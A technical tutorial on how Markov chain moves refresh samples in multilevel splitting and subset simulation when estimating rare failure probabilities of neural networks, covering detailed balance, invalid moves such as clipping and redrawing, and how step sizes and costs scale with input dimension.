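# Markov chain moves for refreshing samples in multilevel splitting and subset simulation of neural network failures

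## How a splitting run refills each level

Multilevel splitting is a Monte Carlo method that uses random samples to estimate the probability of a rare event. Physicists introduced it in the 1950s to study particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules. Structural engineers later developed it under the name subset simulation, for tall buildings and bridges at risk from earthquakes, and Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, treat the two as one method. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks, where the rare event is a wrong output on a random input. The method needs random inputs that lie closer and closer to failure. It gets them by copying the inputs closest to failure so far and moving the copies at random, and the quality of the final estimate depends heavily on how well those moves work.

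### The failure probability and the score

The failure probability p of a trained network is the chance that an input drawn from a given probability distribution makes the network fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists estimating this probability as one of three tasks in testing safety-critical systems, along with finding any failure and finding the most likely one, and describes it as important for acceptance and certification. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposed estimating it for neural networks as an alternative to formal verification, which tries to prove that no failing input exists. Such a proof is infeasible for many large networks, and a single counterexample rules it out without showing how common failures are.

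Splitting also needs a score s(x), a number computed from the network's output that is zero or more exactly when input x causes a failure. For a classifier the usual choice is the largest wrong-class logit minus the right-class logit, a logit being the raw output for a class before the network turns its outputs into probabilities:

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of z_i(x) − z_c(x), where c is the right class.

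An input with score −0.1 is nearly misclassified and one with score −8 is not, but a pass/fail test would treat them alike. Splitting depends on the score to rank safe inputs by how close they are to failure. Webb and colleagues also use a score outside image classification, for a network that gives steering advice to an unmanned aircraft, where a violated property corresponds to a collision.

The tester chooses the input distribution, and p depends on that choice. A common choice is a clean image plus random noise, such as uniform noise of at most ε per pixel. Many samplers work more easily with Gaussian variables, so *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) starts from a latent vector of d independent standard normal numbers and applies a fixed map that turns it into an input. For Gaussian noise, the map multiplies each number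 by the noise level σ and adds the clean pixel. For uniform noise, it replaces each number g with ε(2Φ(g) − 1), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and then adds the clean pixel. For noise spread uniformly over a Euclidean ball in n dimensions, one draws n + 2 standard normal numbers, divides the first n by the length of the whole vector and multiplies them by the radius. The score of a latent vector is the score of the input it maps to.

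Plain Monte Carlo estimates the failure probability p by drawing N inputs, running the network on each and reporting the fraction that fail. In *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, Zuev (2015) derives the relative error of this estimate, meaning its standard deviation divided by p. It is √((1 − p)/(Np)), or about 1/√(Np) when p is small. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/p samples, which is a million for p = 10⁻⁴, a hundred million for 10⁻⁶ and 10¹⁴ for 10⁻¹². The formula doesn't depend on the dimension of the input, so for the same p, an input with thousands of pixels needs no more samples than one with two.

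### A linear example with a known answer

To see whether a splitting run gives the right answer, it helps to have a case where everybody knows what the right answer is. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use the following one. The input x is a standard normal vector in d dimensions, and the score is

s(x) = u·x − τ,

where u is a fixed vector of length one and τ is a number. The projection u·x is itself a standard normal variable, whatever u and d are, so the failure probability is exactly p = Φ(−τ). Setting τ = 4.75 gives about 10⁻⁶, and τ = 7.03 gives about 10⁻¹²; these are the two probabilities on which Tit and colleagues ran their comparison.

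In this example, L is the current threshold on u·x, so the corresponding score level is L − τ, and failure begins when L reaches τ. Only one of the d directions affects the score, and a sampler that uses only scores is not given that direction. A real network's failure region is curved and possibly disconnected, so a method that fails in this linear case is unlikely to do better on an image classifier.

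### Several large probabilities in place of one small one

Choose levels L_0 = −∞ < L_1 < L_2 < … < L_K = 0 on the score. An input can only reach a high level if it also lies above all the lower ones, so the failure probability factorises:

p = P(s(X) ≥ L_1) × P(s(X) ≥ L_2 | s(X) ≥ L_1) × … × P(s(X) ≥ 0 | s(X) ≥ L_{K−1}).

This product formula is exact for any choice of levels. If each factor is around 0.1, a moderate sample is enough to estimate each one well, and six such factors multiply to about 10⁻⁶. In the linear example, the thresholds L that give factors of exactly 0.1 are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75.

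The difficulty has moved into the conditions. To estimate the factor for level k + 1, one needs inputs that follow the level distribution at L_k, which is the input distribution restricted to inputs with a score of at least L_k. If f is the density of the input distribution, the level distribution has density

π_k(x) = f(x) / P(s(X) ≥ L_k) where s(x) ≥ L_k, and zero elsewhere.

In the linear example, the projection along u follows the tail of a normal distribution beyond L, and the distribution in the d − 1 directions at right angles to u is unchanged. The tail is thin, so at L = 4.26 the average particle is only about 0.2 above the threshold, while its coordinate in any direction at right angles to u still has a standard deviation of 1.

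A splitting run uses a Markov chain to sample from π_k because drawing fresh inputs and discarding those below the level would take as much computation as plain Monte Carlo. At L = 3.72, only one draw in 10,000 reaches the level.

### One level, step by step

Splitting algorithms for networks mostly choose the levels as they go, following a scheme that Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and estimation of extreme quantiles and extreme probabilities*, developed for black-box functions. A run carries N inputs, called particles, and keeps a share p0 of them at each level, the survival fraction. With N = 1,000 and p0 = 0.1, the run starts from 1,000 independent draws from the input distribution and an estimate of 1, and then repeats these steps:

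1. Rank the particles by score.
2. Set the new level at the score of the 100th best particle. If that score is above zero, set the level to zero instead.
3. Multiply the estimate by 0.1, the share of particles at or above the level. If the level is zero, multiply by the actual share of failing particles and stop.
4. Discard the 900 particles below the level and copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 particles again.
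5. Move the copies at random, without letting any of them fall below the level.

The value 0.1 is a convention with some support. A smaller p0 means fewer levels but requires more particles per level, because each level is set at a rarer quantile. Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015), in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation*, cite earlier work in which values from 0.1 to 0.3 were about equally efficient. Cérou and Guyader proved that, as N grows, choosing levels from the sample gives the same variance as fixing them beforehand in the best positions. Choosing levels this way introduces a bias of order 1/N, which Papaioannou and colleagues describe as negligible compared with the random scatter of the estimate.

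If the network cannot fail anywhere under the input distribution, the loop would never end, because the levels would keep rising without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate of the failure probability drops below a preset minimum, and report the probability as zero.

Splitting needs far fewer network runs than plain Monte Carlo. If the particles at each level were independent, each factor of 0.1 would have a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1·N)), and the product of all six would have a relative error of 10% with N around 5,400. If each new particle requires one run of the network, that makes roughly 30,000 runs, compared with a hundred million for plain Monte Carlo at p = 10⁻⁶. However, steps 4 and 5 make the particles dependent.

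Without step 5, the run holds 1,000 particles after the first level but only 100 different inputs, with about ten copies of each. The second level keeps the best tenth, which is around ten different inputs, and the third leaves one or two. After that every particle is the same input, the best of the original 1,000 draws, and copying it cannot produce a higher score. In the linear example the largest of 1,000 standard normal numbers is about 3.2 on average, so the run typically gets stuck far short of τ = 4.75, and only the moves can provide new information about the region in between. If the code counts ties as survivors, the share of particles at or above the level is then 1 and the estimate stops changing. If it breaks ties with random numbers, as in Cérou and Guyader's version, the run keeps multiplying the estimate by p0 and the estimate shrinks towards zero.

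### Moving the copies

A Markov chain is a sequence of random positions in which the next position depends only on the current one. The kernel is the random rule that produces the next position. Nearly all kernels in this field first draw a proposal, a candidate position usually near the current one. They then either accept the proposal, and the particle moves there, or reject it, and the particle stays where it is for that step. The acceptance rate is the share of proposals that are accepted.

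A splitting run can reject a candidate for two reasons. The candidate may be too improbable under the input distribution, or its score may lie below the current level. Papaioannou and colleagues show that the acceptance probability is the product of the probabilities of passing each test, so a program can apply the tests one after the other. The second test requires running the network on the candidate, which takes nearly all the computing time. In the linear example with L = 4.26, if a particle is 0.2 above the threshold, any proposal that moves it more than 0.2 backwards along u fails the second test, regardless of the rest of the step.

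The kernel must leave the level distribution invariant, meaning that if a particle follows π_k before the move, it must also follow π_k afterward. Combining an accept-or-reject rule with a ban on leaving the level achieves this. Ordinarily, a Markov chain starts at an arbitrary point, and the user has to discard its early positions, called the burn-in, until the influence of that start has worn off. In splitting, the survivors already follow π_k before they move. They came from π_{k−1}, and selecting those with a score of at least L_k gives exactly the input distribution restricted to scores of at least L_k, which is π_k. Since the moves preserve this distribution, Papaioannou and colleagues conclude that no burn-in is necessary.

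The moves must also spread the copies out over the level distribution, which invariance alone does not guarantee. Each copy on its own has the right distribution, but ten copies of one survivor all start at the same point. A kernel that never moved them would satisfy invariance, and the run would get stuck as described above. Mixing is the speed at which a moved particle loses its dependence on its starting point. When mixing is slow, the 1,000 particles carry far less information than 1,000 independent ones.

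### Two layouts for the refill

Subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting perform steps 4 and 5 differently, and the difference matters when comparing published settings.

In subset simulation, each survivor becomes the first state of a short chain, and every state in the chain becomes a particle. With p0 = 0.1, each chain has ten states, the survivor and nine more, so 100 survivors produce the full 1,000 particles with 900 new network runs. When a proposal is rejected, the chain repeats its current state, and the repeat counts as a particle like any other. The drawback is that neighbouring states in a chain are only one move apart, and the original survivor is still in the sample.

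Zuev ran this layout on the linear example in two dimensions, with failure when the sum of the coordinates exceeds 9, so τ ≈ 6.36 and p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰. With 1,000 particles per level, the run went through nine levels above the initial draw, used 9,100 samples and returned 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. Zuev calls this quite close, which is fair for so small a probability, but the error is about twice the standard deviation that independent particles would give. A single run is weak evidence, but Zuev also repeated the test 100 times in 1,000 dimensions, with 3,000 particles per level. The average estimate nearly matched the exact probability, while plain Monte Carlo with the same budget began to fail for probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. The kernel was a version of Metropolis that treats the coordinates one at a time, so the result doesn't carry over to every other kernel in 1,000 dimensions.

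Adaptive multilevel splitting, in the form that Webb and colleagues use, first draws N = 1,000 copies at random from the 100 survivors, so some survivors get more than ten copies and some fewer. It then applies T moves to each copy and keeps only the last position. This takes N × T network runs per level, or 20,000 with T = 20, the value Tit and colleagues chose in 2023 for the linear example. Every copy ends up T moves away from the survivor it came from, whereas in the ten-state chains of subset simulation the distance ranges from zero to nine moves.

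Tit and colleagues had used a variant that needs less computation in 2021. It discards only the worst particle at each step, which makes the survival fraction 1 − 1/N. It then copies one of the other particles at random, applies T moves to the copy and keeps the last state. They report typical settings of N ≈ 2 and T ≈ 50, against N ≈ 1,000 and T ≈ 1,000 for Webb and colleagues, and put the saving in computation at four orders of magnitude. But unlike Webb and colleagues, they only wanted to decide whether p lies below a critical value, and two particles can be enough for that. The same run gives a very crude estimate of p. With N = 2, each step halves the estimate. For p = 10⁻¹⁰, the number of steps before failure has a mean of about 46 and a standard deviation of nearly 7, even if every move produces an independent particle, so a change of one standard deviation changes the estimate by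 a factor of about a hundred.

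## What makes a move valid

A kernel is valid for splitting if it leaves the level distribution invariant. *Sampling Conditionally on a Rare Event via Generalized Splitting* (2019) defines the kernel at each level by that property and notes that it can be constructed in many ways. Most constructions satisfy a stronger condition, detailed balance, which is easier to verify because it involves only two points at a time.

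### Detailed balance

Write K(x, y) for the probability that one move takes a particle from x to y (for continuous inputs, a probability density). A distribution π is invariant if, for every y,

sum over x of π(x) K(x, y) = π(y).

Checking this directly means adding up the arrivals at y from everywhere else. Detailed balance, also known as reversibility, is the condition

π(x) K(x, y) = π(y) K(y, x) for every pair x, y.

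Under this condition, in a large population of particles that follow π, as many particles go from x to y in one move as go from y to x, so the number at each point stays the same. Summing both sides of the condition over x shows this algebraically. The right-hand side becomes π(y), because the probabilities of going from y to any point, including y itself, add up to one. Tit and colleagues express the condition by requiring that (X, Y) and (Y, X) have the same distribution when X follows π and Y is its position after one move.

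### Proposing a move and staying put below the level

Threshold methods turn a kernel Q that is reversible for the input distribution f into a kernel K that is reversible for the level distribution at L. K draws a candidate y from Q, moves the particle to y if s(y) ≥ L, and otherwise leaves it where it is.

To prove it, take two different inputs x and y that both score at least L. The only way to get from x to y is to propose y, which then passes the score test, so K(x, y) = Q(x, y). The level density π is f divided by the constant c = P(s(X) ≥ L). Therefore

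π(x) K(x, y) = f(x) Q(x, y) / c = f(y) Q(y, x) / c = π(y) K(y, x).

If x = y, the two sides are identical. If x or y lies below the level, both sides are zero, because π is zero there and K never moves a particle from above the level to below it.

The proof makes no assumption about the network, so the score can be jagged or discontinuous. The same Q works at every level, so a tester only has to verify it once, against an input distribution whose formula is known. This is why *Moving Particles* (2014) describes the sampling step as especially simple when a reversible kernel is available. *Rare event simulation using reversible shaking transformations* (Gobet and Liu, 2014) uses reversible random moves in two schemes, one with many interacting particles and one that averages along a single long path. For latent Gaussian vectors, the usual Q is the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson (pCN) proposal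 √(1−b²)·x + b·ξ, where ξ is a fresh standard normal vector.

### A check by hand with four states

Suppose there are only four possible inputs, A, B, C and D, with the following input probabilities and proposal probabilities.

| From | Input probability | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
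| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The proposal is reversible. The products between A and B are 0.5 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.5, which both equal 0.1. Both products are 0.04 between B and C, and 0.02 between C and D.

Now suppose A falls below the level while B, C and D lie above it. The level distribution gives B, C and D probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so 1,000 particles split into 400, 400 and 200. In one move, 200 of the particles at B propose A and stay at B, while 80 go to C. From C, 80 go to B and 40 go to D. From D, 40 go to C. Each state gains as many particles as it loses (80 at B, 120 at C and 40 at D), so the counts remain 400, 400 and 200.

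Reversibility is sufficient for invariance but not necessary. With three equally likely states, a kernel that always moves particles from A to B, B to C and C to A keeps the three counts equal, although no particle ever goes from B to A. But the rejection rule fails for this kernel. If A falls below the level, 1,000 particles should split evenly between B and C. In one move, the 500 at B go to C, while the 500 at C stay there because their proposed move to A is rejected, so all 1,000 end up at C. The threshold construction therefore requires more of a proposal than leaving the input distribution invariant.

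Code that applies two different reversible moves in a row and checks the score only at the end may not leave the level distribution invariant, because the combined move preserves the unrestricted distribution but is usually not reversible. Checking the score after each move avoids this problem, because each checked move leaves the level distribution invariant, so the sequence does too.

### The Metropolis–Hastings test

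The Metropolis–Hastings rule turns almost any proposal into a reversible kernel. If q(y|x) is the density with which the proposal picks y from x, the rule accepts y with probability

a(x, y) = min{1, π(y) q(x|y) / (π(x) q(y|x))}.

Detailed balance holds because π(x) q(y|x) a(x, y) equals the smaller of π(x) q(y|x) and π(y) q(x|y), which stays the same when x and y are swapped. For a symmetric proposal, such as a step in a uniformly random direction, the q terms cancel in the acceptance ratio.

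For a level distribution, the ratio π(y)/π(x) is f(y)/f(x) if y scores at least L, and zero otherwise. The unknown constant c cancels. The acceptance probability therefore factors into a density test and a score test:

a(x, y) = min{1, f(y) q(x|y) / (f(x) q(y|x))} × (1 if s(y) ≥ L, otherwise 0).

The density test, on the left, comes first because it takes almost no computation, and a candidate that fails it never reaches the network.

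In the linear example with L = 4.26, a symmetric proposal that moves a particle from 4.46 to 4.76 along u, and changes no other coordinate, has a density ratio of exp((4.46² − 4.76²)/2), or about 0.25. It fails the density test about three times out of four, and when it passes, it also passes the score test. A proposal to 4.16 always passes the density test, because it is closer to the origin, but fails the score test.

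If the noise is uniform over a box of pixel values and the proposal is symmetric, the density test only checks whether the candidate is still inside the box. Webb and colleagues use this setting for their image classifiers, with a uniform random walk as the proposal. With pCN, the density ratio, including the q terms, is exactly one, so only the score test remains.

The rule also works one coordinate at a time if the coordinates are independent under the input distribution. Each coordinate has its own proposal and density test, and the assembled candidate then undergoes a single score test. Since each coordinate's move is reversible for that coordinate's distribution, the whole candidate is a reversible proposal for f. Rejecting candidates that fail the score test then makes the move reversible for f restricted to inputs that pass it. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset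 Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) gives the full proof.

Skipping the network on candidates that fail the density test saves less computation than it appears to, because the chain also moves less when candidates fail. Papaioannou and colleagues compared several kernels on the linear example, with and without density tests that can fail. All of them needed a similar number of model runs to reach a given accuracy, in every dimension.

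### Invariance, irreducibility and mixing

The identity kernel never moves a particle, so it is useless for splitting. It still satisfies detailed balance for every distribution, because both sides of the equation are zero whenever x and y differ.

A less obvious case arises in the linear example with 1,000 dimensions. Suppose a kernel resamples the 999 directions orthogonal to u and leaves u·x unchanged. The kernel is invariant, and nearly every coordinate looks fresh after a single move, but no particle's score ever changes.

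These kernels lack irreducibility, the ability to move a particle from any starting point to any region that has positive probability under the target. Zuev and colleagues explain that an irreducible chain has only one invariant distribution and converges to it from any start, provided that rejections sometimes make the chain repeat a position, which prevents it from falling into a fixed cycle. Gaussian proposals satisfy irreducibility because their steps can reach anywhere. Uniform proposals may not, although Zuev and colleagues consider irreducibility clear for standard proposals of both kinds. A uniform step has a maximum length, so if the inputs above the level form two separate regions further apart than that length, no sequence of moves leads from one to the other.

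A threshold can disconnect the states above it. In the four-state example, suppose that C, rather than A, is the state below the level. Particles at D can only propose C or D, so they never leave D. The kernel is still reversible for the level distribution, but if no survivor is at D, the run will never reach it.

Mixing describes how quickly a kernel spreads particles across the allowed states. In the earlier version with A below the level, dividing every probability of leaving a state by 1,000 keeps the kernel invariant, and particles can still reach all three allowed states. But a particle at D now leaves with probability 0.0002 per move, so after 20 moves it has a 99.6% probability of still being there. *Moving Particles* uses 20 moves as the usual value, which would be enough for some kernels but is far too few for this one.

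Tit and colleagues prove that the error from using a finite number of moves T shrinks exponentially as T grows, if the proposal density has a positive lower bound that holds for every starting point. They state that their proposals meet this condition. A pCN proposal meets it on a bounded region but not over the whole latent space, because the chance of landing near a given point falls towards zero as the starting point moves away. Even where the theorem applies, the error can shrink very slowly, as in the four-state chain, where some moves are rare.

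### Moves that look right and are wrong

The following mistakes all break invariance. They usually leave irreducibility intact, and the particles may mix quickly, so a run can converge to the wrong distribution.

Clipping is probably the easiest mistake to make with images. Suppose each pixel is uniform between 0 and 1, and the proposal adds a uniform step of at most 0.1 and then clips the result to the allowed range. From 0.95, a quarter of the proposals land on exactly 1. The density there is the same as anywhere else in the range, so an uncorrected test accepts them. But the value 1 has probability zero under the input distribution, so no particles start there and no moves back balance the moves to it. If the score test rejects nothing, one move puts about 5% of pixel values at exactly 0 or 1, which is around 39 pixels in a 28 by 28 image. The correct acceptance probability for a clipped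 candidate is zero, so the program should reject any candidate outside the range. Reflecting the step off the boundary is also valid, because the proposal stays symmetric. Clipping is harmless inside the map from a latent Gaussian vector to the input, because there it is part of the definition of the input distribution and the chain moves in the latent space.

Redrawing until a proposal is accepted avoids repeated positions but changes the distribution of the particles. In the four-state example with A below the level, suppose the program draws again whenever a particle at B proposes A. Then 160 particles move from B to C instead of 80, and the counts after one move are 320, 480 and 200. They eventually settle at 250, 500 and 250. States next to the threshold lose particles because their rejections no longer count. If the next level keeps only C and D, the estimated factor for that level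 is 0.75 instead of the true 0.6. Deleting the repeats from a chain afterwards has the same effect.

Santoso and colleagues published a variant that redraws only until the density test accepts, then applies the score test normally. They computed the transition density numerically for a one-dimensional truncated normal distribution and found that detailed balance was approximately satisfied. Papaioannou and colleagues used this variant to draw 10,000 samples from two such distributions and found that the samples did not follow the target. They then ran full subset simulation on the linear example 500 times per setting, with failure probabilities of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. The variant gave biased estimates, and the bias tended to grow as the number of dimensions increased and as failure became rarer. The kernels that satisfy detailed balance exactly gave essentially unbiased estimates.

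Redrawing replaces the input density f(x) with one proportional to f(x)·r(x), where r(x) is the probability that a proposal from x passes the density test. This gives too much weight to inputs from which proposals are likely to pass.

Delayed rejection is a valid way to try a second candidate after the first is rejected. It adjusts the second candidate's acceptance probability to account for the first rejection. The corrected ratio compares the probability of proposing and rejecting the first candidate from the new position with the probability of doing so from the old one. Papaioannou and colleagues found that a coordinate-wise version helped only in low dimensions and performed like the ordinary coordinate-wise kernel above about five dimensions. A sampler can also retry after a failed score test, but each retry requires another run of the network.

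Langevin steps without the Metropolis–Hastings test introduce an error that can be calculated in the Gaussian case. For a standard normal input and noise variance h, the unadjusted step is (1 − h/2)·x + √h·ξ. With h = 0.4 it multiplies x by 0.8, whereas the pCN step with the same noise multiplies it by √0.6, or about 0.775. This small difference raises the invariant variance of each coordinate from 1 to 1.11, which has little effect on an average but a large effect on tail probabilities. If a splitting run on the linear example with τ = 4.75 uses this step as its proposal and mixes perfectly at every level, it returns nearly 3 × 10⁻⁶, about three times the true probability. Using more particles and more moves reduces the variance of the estimate but not this bias. A smaller h reduces the bias, and the Metropolis–Hastings test removes it.

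A step size that depends on the particle being moved causes a similar problem. Suppose a program gives short steps to particles near the threshold and long steps to the rest, so that fewer candidates fall below the level, and the level distribution puts half its probability in the region near the threshold. If particles outside that region enter it with probability 0.4 per move and particles inside leave with probability 0.1, four fifths of the particles end up near the threshold, and the run will underestimate the next factor. Keeping the q terms in the acceptance ratio corrects this, provided q(y|x) uses the step size at x and q(x|y) uses the step size at y.

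Adapting the step size from past acceptance rates can also make a move invalid, though less obviously. Webb and colleagues give every chain its own step size. After each round of moves, they halve it if that chain's acceptance rate was below 0.234 and multiply it by 1.02 if the rate was above. The kernel is invariant for any fixed step size, but here the step size depends on where the chain has been. The particles with short steps therefore don't follow the level distribution as a group, and moving them by a different rule can distort the whole sample. With up to 1,000 or 2,000 moves per level, much of this dependence has time to fade, and the estimates agreed closely with plain Monte Carlo where that was feasible. Estimates made with 20 moves per level would warrant less confidence. Papaioannou and colleagues also adapt the step size during a level, but they assign survivors to batches at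 random so that a survivor's step size doesn't depend on its position. They call this essential for keeping the estimate asymptotically unbiased.

A tester can catch several of these errors without running the network, because the rejection rule only requires the proposal stage to be reversible for the input distribution. The tester draws several thousand fresh inputs, applies the moves many times with the score test switched off, and compares the distribution before and after. Clipping makes pixel values pile up at 0 and 1, and the unadjusted Langevin step pushes the variance of each coordinate towards 1.11. This check cannot detect redrawing after a failed score test, because no failures occur with the score test off.

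## Random-walk Metropolis and its cost in many dimensions

Random-walk Metropolis is the simplest valid kernel to program, and it works with any input distribution whose density the program can compute. But the density test forces it to take shorter steps as the number of dimensions grows, so a particle needs more moves to get far from where it started.

For standard normal inputs, one move from x at level L goes as follows:

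1. Draw a candidate y = x + σξ, where ξ is a fresh standard normal vector and σ is the step size.
2. Pass y on the density test with probability min{1, exp((|x|² − |y|²)/2)}. If it fails, the particle stays at x.
3. Run the network on y. If s(y) ≥ L, the particle moves to y, and otherwise it stays at x.

### How often the density test passes

Detailed balance makes accepted moves towards the origin and away from it equally common when particles follow the standard normal distribution. The density test accepts every candidate closer to the origin than x, so its acceptance rate is twice the probability of proposing such a candidate.

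The squared length of the candidate is

|y|² = |x|² + 2σ x·ξ + σ²|ξ|².

In many dimensions |x|² and |ξ|² are both close to d. The term σ²|ξ|² therefore adds about σ²d every time, while 2σ x·ξ is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2σ√d. The candidate ends up closer to the origin only if 2σ x·ξ is negative enough to outweigh the σ²d, which has probability Φ(−σ√d/2). The acceptance rate is therefore about

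2Φ(−σ√d/2).

Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so d = 784. With σ = 0.1, a proposed step adds about 7.84 to the squared length, with a standard deviation of about 5.6, and the acceptance rate is 0.16. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528. At the same σ, the acceptance rate is around 10⁻⁸³, so the chain effectively never moves.

Shorter steps pass more often but move the sample less far. The mean squared distance a coordinate travels per move is about σ² times the acceptance rate, which is largest at σ = 2.38/√d, where 23.4% of candidates pass. Neal, Roberts and Yuen (2012), in *Optimal scaling of random walk Metropolis algorithms with discontinuous target densities*, review the theory behind this value for smooth densities with independent, identically distributed coordinates, and report that the value is already close to optimal in ten-dimensional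 simulations. The formula gives σ of about 0.085 for the MNIST image and 0.006 for the colour image.

At the best step size, the squared distance per move is proportional to 1/d, so the number of moves needed to cover a fixed distance is proportional to d. Papaioannou and colleagues cite an efficiency of 0.331/d for this case, so about 3d moves are as useful as one independent draw for averaging a single coordinate. That is about 2,400 moves for the MNIST image and 450,000 for the colour image.

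A splitting run mainly needs the score to mix, which can take fewer moves than the figures above. In the linear example at L = 4.26, the projection u·x varies by only about 0.2 among the particles, and a rough diffusion calculation gives about a tenth as many moves. That is still about 240 for the MNIST image and 45,000 for the colour image, and a real network's score depends on more than one direction.

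Nearly all of the slowdown comes from the density test, which does not involve the network. With σ = 0.085 and L = 4.26, the score test rejects only about 15% of the candidates that pass the density test. It does not get harder as d grows, because the step along u has size σ in any dimension.

### Uniform noise in a box

For uniform noise in a box, the density test only checks that the candidate is still inside the box. In many dimensions this is much stricter than the Gaussian test, because a single pixel outside its range rejects the whole candidate.

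Each pixel's range can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the proposal then adds a uniform random number between −σ and σ to each pixel. A pixel lies within σ of one end of its range with probability 2σ, and the proposal moves such a pixel outside the range a quarter of the time on average. Each pixel therefore leaves its range with probability σ/2, so the acceptance rate for d pixels is (1 − σ/2)^d, or about e^(−σd/2) for small σ. With σ = 0.1 and d = 784, the acceptance rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

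To keep the acceptance rate steady, σ has to shrink like 1/d, compared with 1/√d in the Gaussian case. The squared distance per move then shrinks like 1/d², so the number of moves grows like d². Neal and colleagues proved this for the uniform distribution and for other smooth densities cut off at the ends of the range, with independent and identically distributed coordinates. They followed one coordinate of the chain, sped up time by a factor of d², and showed that its path converges to a diffusion (a continuous random motion) that reflects off both ends. For uniform inputs, the diffusion is fastest at σ = 4/d, where a fraction e⁻² of candidates, about 13.5%, are accepted. The proof assumes that the chain starts in its target distribution, as it does in splitting.

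The table compares the Gaussian and the box at their best step sizes. The step for the box is given as a fraction of the pixel's range. Its value in the last column, about 0.55d², comes from applying the efficiency measure from the Gaussian case to the diffusion for the box. None of the figures include the score test.

| Input | d | Gaussian step σ | Moves per independent draw | Box step σ | Moves per independent draw |
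|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.085 | 2,400 | 0.005 | 340,000 |
| CIFAR-10 colour image, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.043 | 9,300 | 0.0013 | 5 million |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.006 | 450,000 | 0.00003 | 13 billion |

Sampling in the box can also slow down as the level rises. If the density at the ends of the range averages f* instead of 1, the best step is 4/(f*d) and diffusion slows by a factor of f*². If a network's score rises as pixels approach their limits, particles will crowd near the faces of the box at high levels. In the extreme case, a particle almost exactly in a corner can move only if every coordinate steps inward, which has a probability below 10⁻³⁰ in 100 dimensions. Neal and colleagues regard such a start as pathological, and it is for inputs drawn uniformly from the box, but nobody has shown in general that high-scoring inputs lie away from corners.

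The d² growth can be avoided. Neal and colleagues show that changing only a share c of the coordinates in each move, with a correspondingly longer step, makes the chain explore 1/c times faster, so changing all of them at once is slowest. The benefit for a network is limited, because every move still needs a forward pass (one run of the network on one input), and the number of moves grows like d even when each move changes only one coordinate. They also point out that transforming a bounded range to an unbounded one before running the chain can make it an order of magnitude more efficient. Running the chain on a latent Gaussian vector does this for pixel noise, and turns the problem in the right half of the table into the one in the left half.

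### Testing each coordinate by itself

The density test takes almost no computation, so a program could repeat steps 1 and 2 many times and run the network only once at the end. This is valid because a reversible kernel repeated any number of times is still reversible. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck found a more direct solution in 2001, when they introduced subset simulation. Their modified Metropolis algorithm, as Zuev and colleagues describe it, applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule one coordinate at a time. A coordinate that fails its own density test keeps its old value, and the network runs once on the assembled vector.

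The ordinary algorithm multiplies the density ratios of all d coordinates and rejects the entire candidate if the product is too small. The modified algorithm tests each coordinate separately and rejects only those that fail. With Gaussian steps of σ = 0.1, about 97% of coordinates pass, so some 760 of the 784 pixels in the MNIST example change at every attempt. The whole-vector test would have rejected 84% of candidates generated with the same steps. The share of coordinates that pass doesn't depend on d, so the step size no longer has to shrink to satisfy the density test. In the box, a step of 0.1 moves about 95% of the pixels.

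The proposal can also be much wider. According to Papaioannou and colleagues, Au and Beck suggested a uniform proposal that reaches one unit to either side of the current value, and found that the proposal's shape hardly mattered. Zuev and colleagues add that its spread does matter, because both very short and very long steps leave successive states strongly correlated.

With long steps, many candidates fail the score test. About 80% of the coordinates pass their own tests with Au and Beck's proposal, but these tests are more likely to accept values closer to zero, so the assembled candidate tends to fall back towards ordinary inputs. If u in the linear example gives all coordinates equal weight and d is large, a candidate's projection is on average 0.88 times the old one, with a standard deviation of about 0.47. A particle at 4.46 produces candidates centred on 3.93, and most of them miss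 the level at 4.26. Averaged over all particles at that level, about 27% of candidates pass the score test. At L = 6.71, the last level before failure when p = 10⁻¹², only 9% do.

These percentages are the same in a thousand dimensions as in a million. The tester still has to shorten the step as failure gets rarer, but not as the number of pixels grows. The modified algorithm doesn't help, however, if the score is difficult to work with, for instance if the inputs above the level form a thin curved region or several separate ones. It changes nearly every coordinate without any information about which changes will keep the score above the level.

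### The first runs on neural networks

Webb and colleagues seem to have been the first to apply multilevel splitting to neural networks. They used the ordinary random walk and accepted or rejected each proposed vector as a whole, based on its density. Their image experiments used uniform noise in a box, for which the number of moves grows like d².

The acceptance formula in their paper rejects any candidate outside the box, and the paper mentions no separate treatment of the edge. Anyone who reuses the code should check that it also rejects these candidates rather than clipping them to the box.

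The first experiment used a small network that takes six inputs and classifies the trajectories of two cars as colliding or not. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of its 500 properties can fail and 328 cannot. With p0 = 0.1, N = 10,000 and T = 1,000, splitting returned zero for all 328 and found a failure for each of the 172. Plain Monte Carlo with ten billion samples missed the eight rarest and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for a typical splitting run. The method did well here, but the kernel has no trouble with dimension when there are only six inputs, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform on images.

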